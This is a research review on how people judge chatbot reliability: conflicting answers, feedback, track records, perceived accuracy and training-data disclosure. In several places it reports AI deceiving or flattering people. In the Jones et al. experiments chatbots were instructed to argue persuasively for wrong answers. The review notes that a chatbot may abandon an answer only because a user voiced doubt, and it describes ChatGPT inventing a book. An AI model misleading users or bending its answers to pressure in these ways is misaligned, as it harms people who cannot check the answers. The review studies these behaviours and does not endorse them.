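If two conflicting answers make people a little more sceptical, ten might have a larger effect. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested this with 19 people at their university, 17 of whom were studying for a master's degree or a doctorate. Each participant received one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how an engineer can maintain a healthy work-life balance. They saw GPT-4's replies as one answer, as ten answers in a plain list, and as ten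 answers with similar parts highlighted in the same colour. After each format, they filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the system, how human it seemed and how hard the task had been.

The format made no significant difference to any of these ratings. However, a study with 19 people would usually be too small to detect a change in trust below about 0.7 standard deviations, which is several times the effect that Lee and colleagues found. The average also combines questions where the ten answers agreed with questions where they conflicted, and agreement and conflict should affect trust in opposite directions.

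In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from inconsistent answers. After seeing conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle, one participant thought, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about." Another, who had asked about the light bulb, took variation as a sign of knowledge. This participant thought the ten answers contained more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not", and found the system "really knowledgeable" because it could rephrase things and find lesser-known facts. A participant who had asked for advice trusted ten answers more than one because they could always find something they approved of among the ten.

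People may be right to welcome varied advice, since several suggestions can be good at once. Welcoming varied answers to a factual question is risky, because someone who looks through ten answers for one they like will probably find it, and it may be what they already believed.

Some participants found agreement between the answers very convincing. One saw the same main answer about Jupiter ten times and concluded that the model was "very confident" and might be using a reliable database. Another said that if the main answer never changed, they would not even check it on Google. The earlier calculation with repeated answers showed that agreement makes a guess unlikely but does little to rule out an error that the system repeats.

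The logic puzzle shows that the most common answer can be wrong. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is which of them has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten replies that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight began by naming Keira. Two of those eight went on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother, so a reader who followed the reasoning had a better chance of finding the right answer than one who chose the most common answer.

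### Lower reliance or better reliance?

To find out whether contradictions improve people's judgment or only lower their trust, researchers have to show contradictions alongside both right and wrong answers, then check whether people reject the wrong ones more readily.

Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The researchers counted how many participants switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. When the three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the answer that two of them gave as the AI's answer. Their figures add up to the following totals.

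| Passages | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Adopted the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree (one, two or three passages) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone switched to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When one passage disagreed with the rest, about a quarter fewer people switched. Whether the majority was right again made almost no difference, so the disagreement did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, only 16 people faced a wrong majority, so the true switching rate in that group could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

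Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 604 participants, in which Theta contradicted itself equally often in right and wrong answers. Contradictions lowered agreement with Theta from 85% to 62%, but participants answered 45.1% of the questions correctly when Theta was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself. Theta was right half the time, so accuracy could stay the same only if people rejected about as many additional right answers as wrong ones.

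How much this reaction hurts people's accuracy depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and contradictions are as common in its right answers as in its wrong ones. If a contradiction makes people 23 percentage points less likely to agree with it, their accuracy on contradictory answers falls by about 18 points. They lose about 21 points by rejecting right answers and gain about 2 by rejecting wrong ones.

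Chen and colleagues' participants weren't necessarily foolish. They couldn't have known that the researchers had spread the contradictions evenly, and outside the laboratory a contradiction often is a sign of error. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right ones. Suppose that a chatbot is right on 80% of questions and contradicts itself in 25% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones (the 5% is invented). In 1,000 answers, it will contradict itself in 50 wrong ones and 40 right ones. An answer with a contradiction then has a 44% chance of being right, compared with 84% for one without.

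A calibrated user of this chatbot would treat a contradictory answer to a yes-or-no question roughly like a coin toss. By that standard, the people who still followed 62% or 70% of contradictory answers relied on them too much. But even if they distrusted an answer, they would need to work through the reasoning, consult a source or already know something about the subject to decide which answer to give instead.

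### Agreement can mislead as much as contradiction

If people rely less on an AI system when they see a contradiction, they may also rely on it more when they see agreement, even if agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the assessments agreed.

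People followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. This differs from the experiments with Theta, perhaps because the system still gave a single final recommendation, which may have suggested that it had already resolved the conflict. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system made people rely less on the system, whether or not it was correct.

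Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI systems. Participants first predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They then read each system's advice and explanation and could revise their prediction. Each system was right on 70% of the cases.

Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, people tended to follow them even when they were wrong. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while a wide split confused people and led them to rely on the advice less appropriately.

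Two differences in design may explain why three advisers helped in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, while results were poor with three passages in Lee and colleagues'. Tsuchiya and Baba made participants pass an attention check on each piece of advice, so participants could not skim. The advisers were also different models, chosen to vary in their predictions on individual cases. Three such models are less likely to share an error than three replies from one chatbot, so their majority is more useful.

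### Showing users where the answers differ

Contradictions seem to help more when they point to a specific claim the user can examine. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports a study with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. These users often cannot check a description against the picture, and some already compare the output of several apps.

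The researchers built a tool that has three models each describe an image three times and compares the nine descriptions. It lists where they agree and disagree, for example when a cat has long hair in one model's description and short hair in another's. It can also combine the alternatives in a single description, for example by calling a chair "red, pink, or magenta" and giving the number of descriptions that support each colour.

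Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this tool as with a single description, and they rated the descriptions as less reliable. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. The tool saved them from remembering and comparing nine long texts, which is especially hard with a screen reader because it reads the texts aloud one after another.

This is the most encouraging result for showing users contradictions, but the sample was only 15 people, who had more reason than most users to look for errors. Good calibration requires trusting correct details as well as finding unreliable claims, and people who become more suspicious may doubt more of the correct details too.

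### Would people react the same way in everyday use?

Most of these experiments made contradictions much easier to see than they usually are. The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Swoopes and colleagues showed the answers side by side, and Theta's contradictions appeared within a single reply of about 100 words. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question a week apart has to remember the first answer or look it up. People who expect the same answer, as many of the Copilot users did, may never ask twice.

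Records of real conversations suggest that people usually accept an answer without visibly questioning it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. This figure doesn't count checks made elsewhere or users who left without replying, so it doesn't measure how often people check answers. Still, it suggests that users often have no second answer to compare with the first.

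When users do ask "Are you sure?", the AI answers in the same conversation and may change its answer only because they expressed doubt. Contradictions prompted this way may therefore be less informative than those in the experiments.

The models were also old by current standards. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Swoopes and colleagues used GPT-4, and both experiments with Theta used text from GPT-4o. Newer models probably make fewer obvious slips like the one about Brazil's population. If their wrong answers come with more consistent explanations, users will lose one of the few warnings they can see for themselves, and may follow those errors at a rate closer to 83% than to 70%.

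People describe their own reactions as more selective than these experiments suggest. The users Ryser and colleagues surveyed said they became more selective about when to trust chatbots after getting false answers, but they did not generally stop trusting them. Some relied on intuition to spot errors. Nobody compared these self-reports with how often the users accepted wrong answers. But the users had also had time to learn from mistakes they discovered, whereas the participants who worked with Theta answered eight questions and never found out during the task which of its answers were right.

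## Can people learn how reliable a system is from using it?

People can learn how far to rely on an AI system if they soon find out whether its answers were right. Without this feedback, their behaviour may not change even if the system gives one wrong answer after another. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with and without feedback.

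### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated how sure they were. Most questions were about physics, probability or logic. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

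The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In every group it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

- *Experiment 1* gave 123 students the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about.
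- *Experiment 2* repeated this with 128 students but no feedback.
- *Experiment 3* randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. About half of them talked to a chatbot, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.
- *Experiment 4* gave feedback to 263 American adults recruited online. Their adviser was either a chatbot or another participant, and they had been fairly sure of their answers to all five questions.

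The table gives the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question.

| | Chatbot right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |

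People followed an accurate chatbot much more often than an inaccurate one when they received feedback, but without it, how accurate the chatbot was made no measurable difference. In Experiment 3, the consistently wrong chatbot even persuaded more people than the accurate one (48% against 38%), but those two groups had only 97 people in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even with feedback, people in Experiment 1 followed the bad adviser too often. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. Anyone who expected the adviser to keep being wrong would never have switched to its answer, but 61% did. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

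Experience with other chatbots might justify some of this. A participant might treat the chatbot as if it had already answered nine out of ten questions correctly. After four wrong answers, its record would be nine out of 14, or 64%, so someone only 60% sure of their own answer would still have reason to switch to the chatbot's. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get four independent questions wrong in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so the participant should suspect that this one is less reliable than the others.

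Feedback taught people how much to follow the adviser overall, but not how to recognise its next mistake. In Experiment 1, a chatbot was right on the first four questions and then argued for a wrong answer on the fifth, which 96% of people accepted. Trusting a source with that record is reasonable, but it makes the next error harder to catch.

### Trust starts high

People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it until it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, the chatbot won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers.

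A perfect record then seemed to add little, since the chatbot's success rate rose only from 83% to 90%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the chatbot had argued for the right answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones. Compared with first conversations in which it was right about half the time, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%. So trust can probably grow, but not by much, because it starts high.

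A good record barely increased how often people followed human advisers. They did so 51% of the time if the adviser had been right on all four questions and 45% if the adviser had been right on two. The advisers may have undermined themselves by making false statements, which they did in 35% of the conversations where they were defending a correct answer, compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

If trust starts high and falls mainly when people learn of errors, users who never learn of any will keep trusting the system about as much as they did at first.

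### Noticing errors without doubting the system

People without feedback did notice some of the chatbot's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several of its false claims were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

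This resistance also depended on people's confidence in their first answer. Across the four experiments, a chatbot was an estimated 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong for people who had been 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive for people who had been 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. Students who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, although very few claimed advanced knowledge.

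Even people who knew the chatbot was unreliable could not tell why. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong chatbot 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things, compared with 3.0 for the accurate one. They rated two explanations almost equally, giving 5.7 to honest mistakes and 5.9 to instructions to mislead them, which were the real cause. The consent form mentioned that the study involved some deception, which may have raised the second rating.

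Other studies have found that people can judge advice without feedback. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated numbers with ChatGPT's help and gave its advice less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Numbers can also be obviously wrong, such as a date of 1450 for the US constitution, which would show that an adviser knows little about history. An adviser's ignorance is harder to detect when they choose between two plausible options.

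People can also test an adviser on questions they already know the answer to. The design by Jones and colleagues prevented this, because participants had answered half of the first four questions confidently but incorrectly. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right more often when they feel sure, so they may learn more from a few test questions than these participants could.

The results have other limitations. A chatbot told to persuade will defend a wrong answer harder than one that has made an ordinary mistake. The first three experiments used students at one American university, who were not rewarded for accuracy, and GPT-4.5, which is no longer available. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and a broader group of adults, but everyone in it received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students using the older model. Five short conversations in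 one sitting are also much less experience than a regular user has.

### Why everyday use rarely supplies feedback

Participants in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer immediately after every conversation. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why users outside the experiment rarely get such clear feedback. People usually ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Other results have many causes, so someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on their application was the reason. Some questions, such as why a friend has stopped calling, may never get a definite answer.

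Programming is a partial exception, because a program that crashes gives immediate feedback. But a program can also run and produce the wrong result.

Feedback can mislead users if it reveals only some of a system's errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of a user's questions correctly, and the user discovers one in four of its errors and assumes that every other answer was correct. The chatbot will seem to be right 95% of the time. A user who checks only suspicious answers, and judges the chatbot by those alone, will think it is worse than it is.

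Even users who found out whether every answer was right would need many answers to judge a chatbot's reliability. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user who checks 20 answers has a 21% chance of finding two errors or fewer, and two is the number to expect from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The user would also learn little about the chatbot's accuracy on tax law from checking 20 answers about cooking, and so would have to start again for each subject.

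### Guessing from one answer to another

People can't check a chatbot on every subject, so they generalise. They assume, as they would with a person, that a system that solves a hard problem can solve an easier one of the same kind. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

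For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, should not affect what they expect in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Failure on an easy question had an especially large effect. People tend to doubt a model's ability in chemistry after it gets a basic question about colours wrong, but they learn little about that ability when it gets the question right.

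These inferences suit human abilities better than those of a language model. The researchers found pairs of questions where people who saw a correct answer became more confident about the second question, which the model then got wrong. The model was Llama-2 70B, released by Meta in 2023:

- It worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but failed at a short sum with brackets and negative numbers.
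- It followed players as they swapped positions in a football match and correctly named Claire's final position. In an almost identical problem, it got Alice's wrong.
- It knew what Hume thought morality was based on, but misjudged which of two people had done something clearly wrong: one who stabbed someone in the heart, or one who took away a son's games for skipping school.

Today's models are far stronger and would probably not make these particular mistakes, but the general problem does not depend on them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Suppose that users of the first model soon see its limits and ask it only for arithmetic, while users of the second see it do advanced calculus and so trust it with all three subjects, asking about each equally often.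 The first model's users always get right answers, while the second model's users get them only two thirds of the time, even though their model is more capable.

The researchers tested whether stronger real models had this problem by comparing predicted human expectations with the answers of eight models. Each question scored *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is the chance people would give the model of being right, *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if not, and *α* is the weight given to errors. They then scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. With *α* at 1, which suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. With *α* at 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379, because people would have expected it to succeed on many of the questions it got wrong.

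That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best score at the strict setting was 0.392, only 0.013 above GPT-4's, and the researchers sampled just 500 pairs of questions. They also predicted people's expectations instead of asking anyone about GPT-4.

Newer models can still be uneven in ways users would not guess. For example, when Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the models did better on general-knowledge questions in some cases and worse in others. A user who had learned which questions the system handled well would have had to learn this again.

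### Perceived and actual accuracy

Without a reliable record, a user has to judge each answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 122 Americans answers from three language models, with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers.

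Readers rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the text.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

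In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Participants' own answers were no more accurate, probably because most participants lacked specialist knowledge.

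The three models are now old, but experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people still have this difficulty. On the fifth question in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, chatbots running GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 persuaded people 81% of the time when the chatbot was right and 78% when it was wrong. These chatbots were trying to persuade, so the comparison is not exact. High trust is more justified on average when a chatbot is more accurate, but the remaining errors are no easier to see.

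### What people do in everyday use

Records of real use show the same gap between correcting an answer and doubting the system. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. The students often corrected the chatbot, and 80 messages contained the word "wrong", but only six contained "are you sure". Seven of the 36 students visibly tested whether they could trust an answer. The students rarely went from correcting an answer to questioning the system's reliability in general, and none asked which version they were using or whether it could search the web.

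Some students simply ended the conversation. One asked for recent young-adult novels, and ChatGPT invented a book called *Floodlight*, with a detailed plot and a publication date of January 2022. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student asked one more question, on another topic, and then left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but this student may have believed the answer and gone to look for the book.

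If catching an error taught users to be more careful, they should question more answers later in the same conversation. The conversations covered in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* do not clearly show this. Within a single conversation, the estimated effect of questioning one answer on the chance of questioning the next ranged from a decrease of 3 percentage points to an increase of 8, depending on the method. Across all conversations, users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference arose because some conversations involve a lot of questioning throughout. Conversations about technical help were more than twice as likely as those about writing to involve heavy questioning, perhaps because users could try the advice and see it fail.

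Deliberately looking for faults may not help much either. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 Americans were asked to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, they often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem.

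Each participant had only about two conversations with the chatbot, so finding no problems was weak evidence that it was safe. If a chatbot gives a problematic response in one conversation out of 20, someone who has two conversations will see no problems about 90% of the time. The rise in trust among people who did find problems is harder to justify, unless they had expected worse. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants treated the chatbot's responses as deliberate and reasoned, and judged the chatbot by how useful it seemed.

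Users who suspect an error also have to check it properly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used it to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some of those who accepted many errors had hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. Those who accepted few had read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

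People's own reports are more varied. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that false answers had not changed their trust in chatbots, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the large drops happened during the survey, when respondents saw an example of a false answer. One of them now felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me". This fits the experiments with feedback, because these respondents had used chatbots without knowing about such errors and lost trust only when the survey showed them one.

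In response, one person went back to "normal 'googling'" for information, and a small group avoided chatbots altogether or for particular subjects. This protects them from false answers, but it also stops them from learning more about the system. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much will keep using it, and may eventually trust it less after running into an error, but someone who has stopped using it will not find out whether it improves or was already reliable on the questions they care about.

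## What can a user not tell without the system's internal state or training data?

Users can't see most of the facts they would need to judge a chatbot on grounds such as how it works or what its maker built it to do. People who rarely find out whether its answers were right could otherwise rely on those facts. When two answers conflict, the facts could help them decide which one to prefer and how many other answers to doubt.

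### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See held that trust in a machine can rest on its performance, process or purpose, but a chatbot user sees only part of each.

| Ground for trust | What it covers | What a chatbot user can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably | Their own conversations and published test scores | How often it is wrong, and what it tells other people |
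| Process | How the system works, and whether its methods suit the task | General descriptions of language models | The weights, the computation and the training data |
| Purpose | Why the designers built it, and whether the user is using it for that | Advertising and published policies | The company's instructions, and which replies it rewarded in training |

Lee and See noted that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on one. Chatbot users who infer sound methods and good intentions from a run of helpful answers may think they have three grounds for trust, but all three rest on those answers, so a single contradiction can undermine them all.

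### Trusting the reasoning or trusting the tests

Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from what a user trusts a system to do, such as answer correctly or treat all races equally. They call this a *contract*, and they describe two sources of well-founded trust that a system will keep it:

- *Intrinsic trust* comes from how the system reaches its decisions. The user has to understand its real reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies.
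- *Extrinsic trust* comes from tests of the system's behaviour. This is like trusting a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school with strict exams.

An ordinary chatbot user has almost no basis for intrinsic trust. They cannot see the computation, and if they ask for an explanation, the chatbot generates more text, which may not describe that computation. Even seeing the real process might not be enough. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to a verdict, but if the task needs expert knowledge, they can't tell whether those are the right questions.

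Extrinsic trust is more realistic, since users can read test scores and expert opinions. But users can trust a test only if its answer key is correct, its questions resemble the ones they will ask, and its score measures what they care about. The system must also not have changed much since the test. If the company replaced the model in June, a score from March is weak evidence about the new one, and users may not know about the change.

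Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company with a large budget may produce both a good model and an attractive interface. People who trust the system because of its interface may be right, but they would trust it just as much if the model were bad. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose measuring people's trust before and after making the system better or worse. The experiments by Jones and colleagues came close to this test. Without feedback, students were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times, so little of their reliance was warranted in this sense.

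### One contradiction with four possible causes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on Monday whether the owner of a particular new phone can replace its battery at home, and it says yes. On Thursday they ask again in the same words, and it says no. Web search and memory are off. The user can't tell from the two answers whether the model was guessing, its training data included little about this phone, the company added a hidden instruction, or the company replaced the model.

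| Cause | Hidden fact that would identify it | How trust should change |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The probabilities the model gave to yes and no | Trust neither answer, and doubt others where the probabilities are just as close |
| A gap in the training data | How much the training text included about this phone | Trust neither answer, and doubt others about this phone and similar new products |
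| A hidden instruction | The company's instructions on both days | Doubt answers that the instruction could affect, such as advice on repairs, but not answers about arithmetic |
| A changed version | The model version on both days, and how each does on such questions | Prefer the answer from the better version, and give less weight to experience with the old one |

The causes can overlap, because a model often guesses because of a gap in its training data. A user who knew about the gap would still know which other answers to doubt. The wording of an instruction would matter too. A company might discourage home repairs because it wants to sell its own repair service, or because batteries have caught fire. If there had been fires, the Thursday answer could be the better one.

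A calculation with invented numbers shows how much knowing the cause would help a user choose between the two answers. Suppose the four causes are equally likely. The Thursday answer has a 50% chance of being right if the model was guessing or had a gap in its data, 30% if the company wanted to sell repairs, and 80% if a better model had replaced the old one. A user who doesn't know the cause and chooses the Thursday answer will be right 52.5% of the time. A user who knows the cause would choose the Monday answer if the company wanted to sell repairs and the Thursday answer otherwise, and would be right 62.5% of the time.

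The user can narrow down the cause by asking five more times on Thursday, each time in a new conversation. A mixture of answers would suggest guessing, perhaps because of a gap in the training data. Five more noes would make guessing unlikely and point to an instruction or a new version, but the user couldn't tell which, since either can replace one steady answer with another.

### What the training data would reveal

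A user would find it especially useful to know what the training data covers, when it ends, and whether it includes the questions in published tests.

Knowing a model's *coverage*, or how much its training data includes about each subject, would help users decide which subjects to trust it on. The programming assistant gave the right column names for the *Titanic* dataset but invented some for an obscure weather dataset. Its training data probably included a great deal about the first and little about the second, and a user who knew this would have checked the weather program more carefully. But wide coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. The three models that gave the wrong answer about Scrum's product owner had probably been trained on many texts that made the same error.

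*The cut-off date* is when a model's training text ends. A user who knew that a chatbot's training text ended before the 2024 Games would recognise the answer "Paris and Tokyo have hosted the same number of Summer Olympics" as out of date rather than a random mistake. Many companies publish a cut-off date, but it can make a model seem more current than it is. People keep writing about events for years, so the training text usually contains less about the last few months before the cut-off than text collected later would.

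*Overlap between training data and test questions* can make a test score misleading. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data with their answers. The model gets 95% of those right, partly from memory, and 70% of the other 700. Its published score is 77.5%, but a user with new questions of the same difficulty should expect 70%. Nobody outside the company can make this correction without knowing which questions overlapped.

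### Do people use information about training data well?

Most research on showing training data to users concerns systems that make one kind of decision, such as whether to admit a student, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed short pages that answered questions about a system's training data, including how developers had collected it, which groups of people it represented and what problems it had.

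Anik and Bunt first interviewed 17 people about the idea. All were interested, but the two machine learning experts among them worried that people without such training would not understand the information. The researchers then showed revised pages for four hypothetical systems to 27 people, including 10 with no technical background. Two of the systems had data with obvious faults, such as small samples and an uneven mix of races, while the other two had fairly balanced data.

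Participants gave the systems with faulty data a median trust score of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others. Lower trust was appropriate, but the faulty data may not explain the whole difference. The systems with faulty data recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, while the others assessed university applications and identified speakers by voice. People may distrust automated bail decisions however good the data is, and Anik and Bunt had no comparison group that rated the systems without seeing the pages. Participants also never used the systems, so the study could not show whether the information helped them spot wrong decisions.

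In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants based their trust on the information the pages gave about the data. One of them remarked that "just being honest about your specs" doesn't make the specs good. The other five trusted the systems more just because the organisation had disclosed something. Disclosure may be evidence of an organisation's intentions, but these five would presumably have trusted the systems more even if a page had described bad data. Another participant lost trust because they had imagined a clever algorithm processing the data and learned that online workers had done some of it. But people often do this work, and it is not in itself a fault.

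Healthcare experts in *EXMOS* (2024) reported more trust in a system's predictions when it showed them problems in its data. They could also change the training data themselves, which gave them a sense of control that chatbot users don't have.

More detail can make people feel better informed, but that feeling doesn't show that they are. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) describes a study in which 32 people read either summaries or detailed accounts of training data. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. Anik and Bunt warn that this understanding could be an illusion. They asked participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the lists were hard to score because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same facts.

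Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed that true information about training data can make people's judgments worse. They built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone would pass.

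In the experiment, 83 people each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. Another group also saw the model's accuracy figures. The last group saw all this plus charts comparing the candidate with the training data, and the real exam results of three similar people. All of this information was true, but none of it showed which facts the model used.

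People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, while the others followed 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in the study worked out the full rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately chose misleading information, so the result doesn't mean that all disclosure backfires. In the 2021 study, the pages about faulty data gave people reasons to expect errors, whereas the charts in this experiment implied that grades and class rank mattered even though the model ignored them. One sentence stating that the model used only race and gender would have been far more useful than the charts.

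### What companies disclose

Chatbot users usually get much less information about training data than the participants in these studies did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 disclosure items. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36.

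The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the comparison is imperfect because Wan and colleagues changed many of the items and added new companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so users can't correct a published score as in the example above. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers can demand information before signing a contract.

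Even when a model's weights are public, users may not be able to find out everything it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Full disclosure is possible, though, and the report describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

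California and the European Union now require companies to publish summaries of what their training data contains. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shape AI systems.

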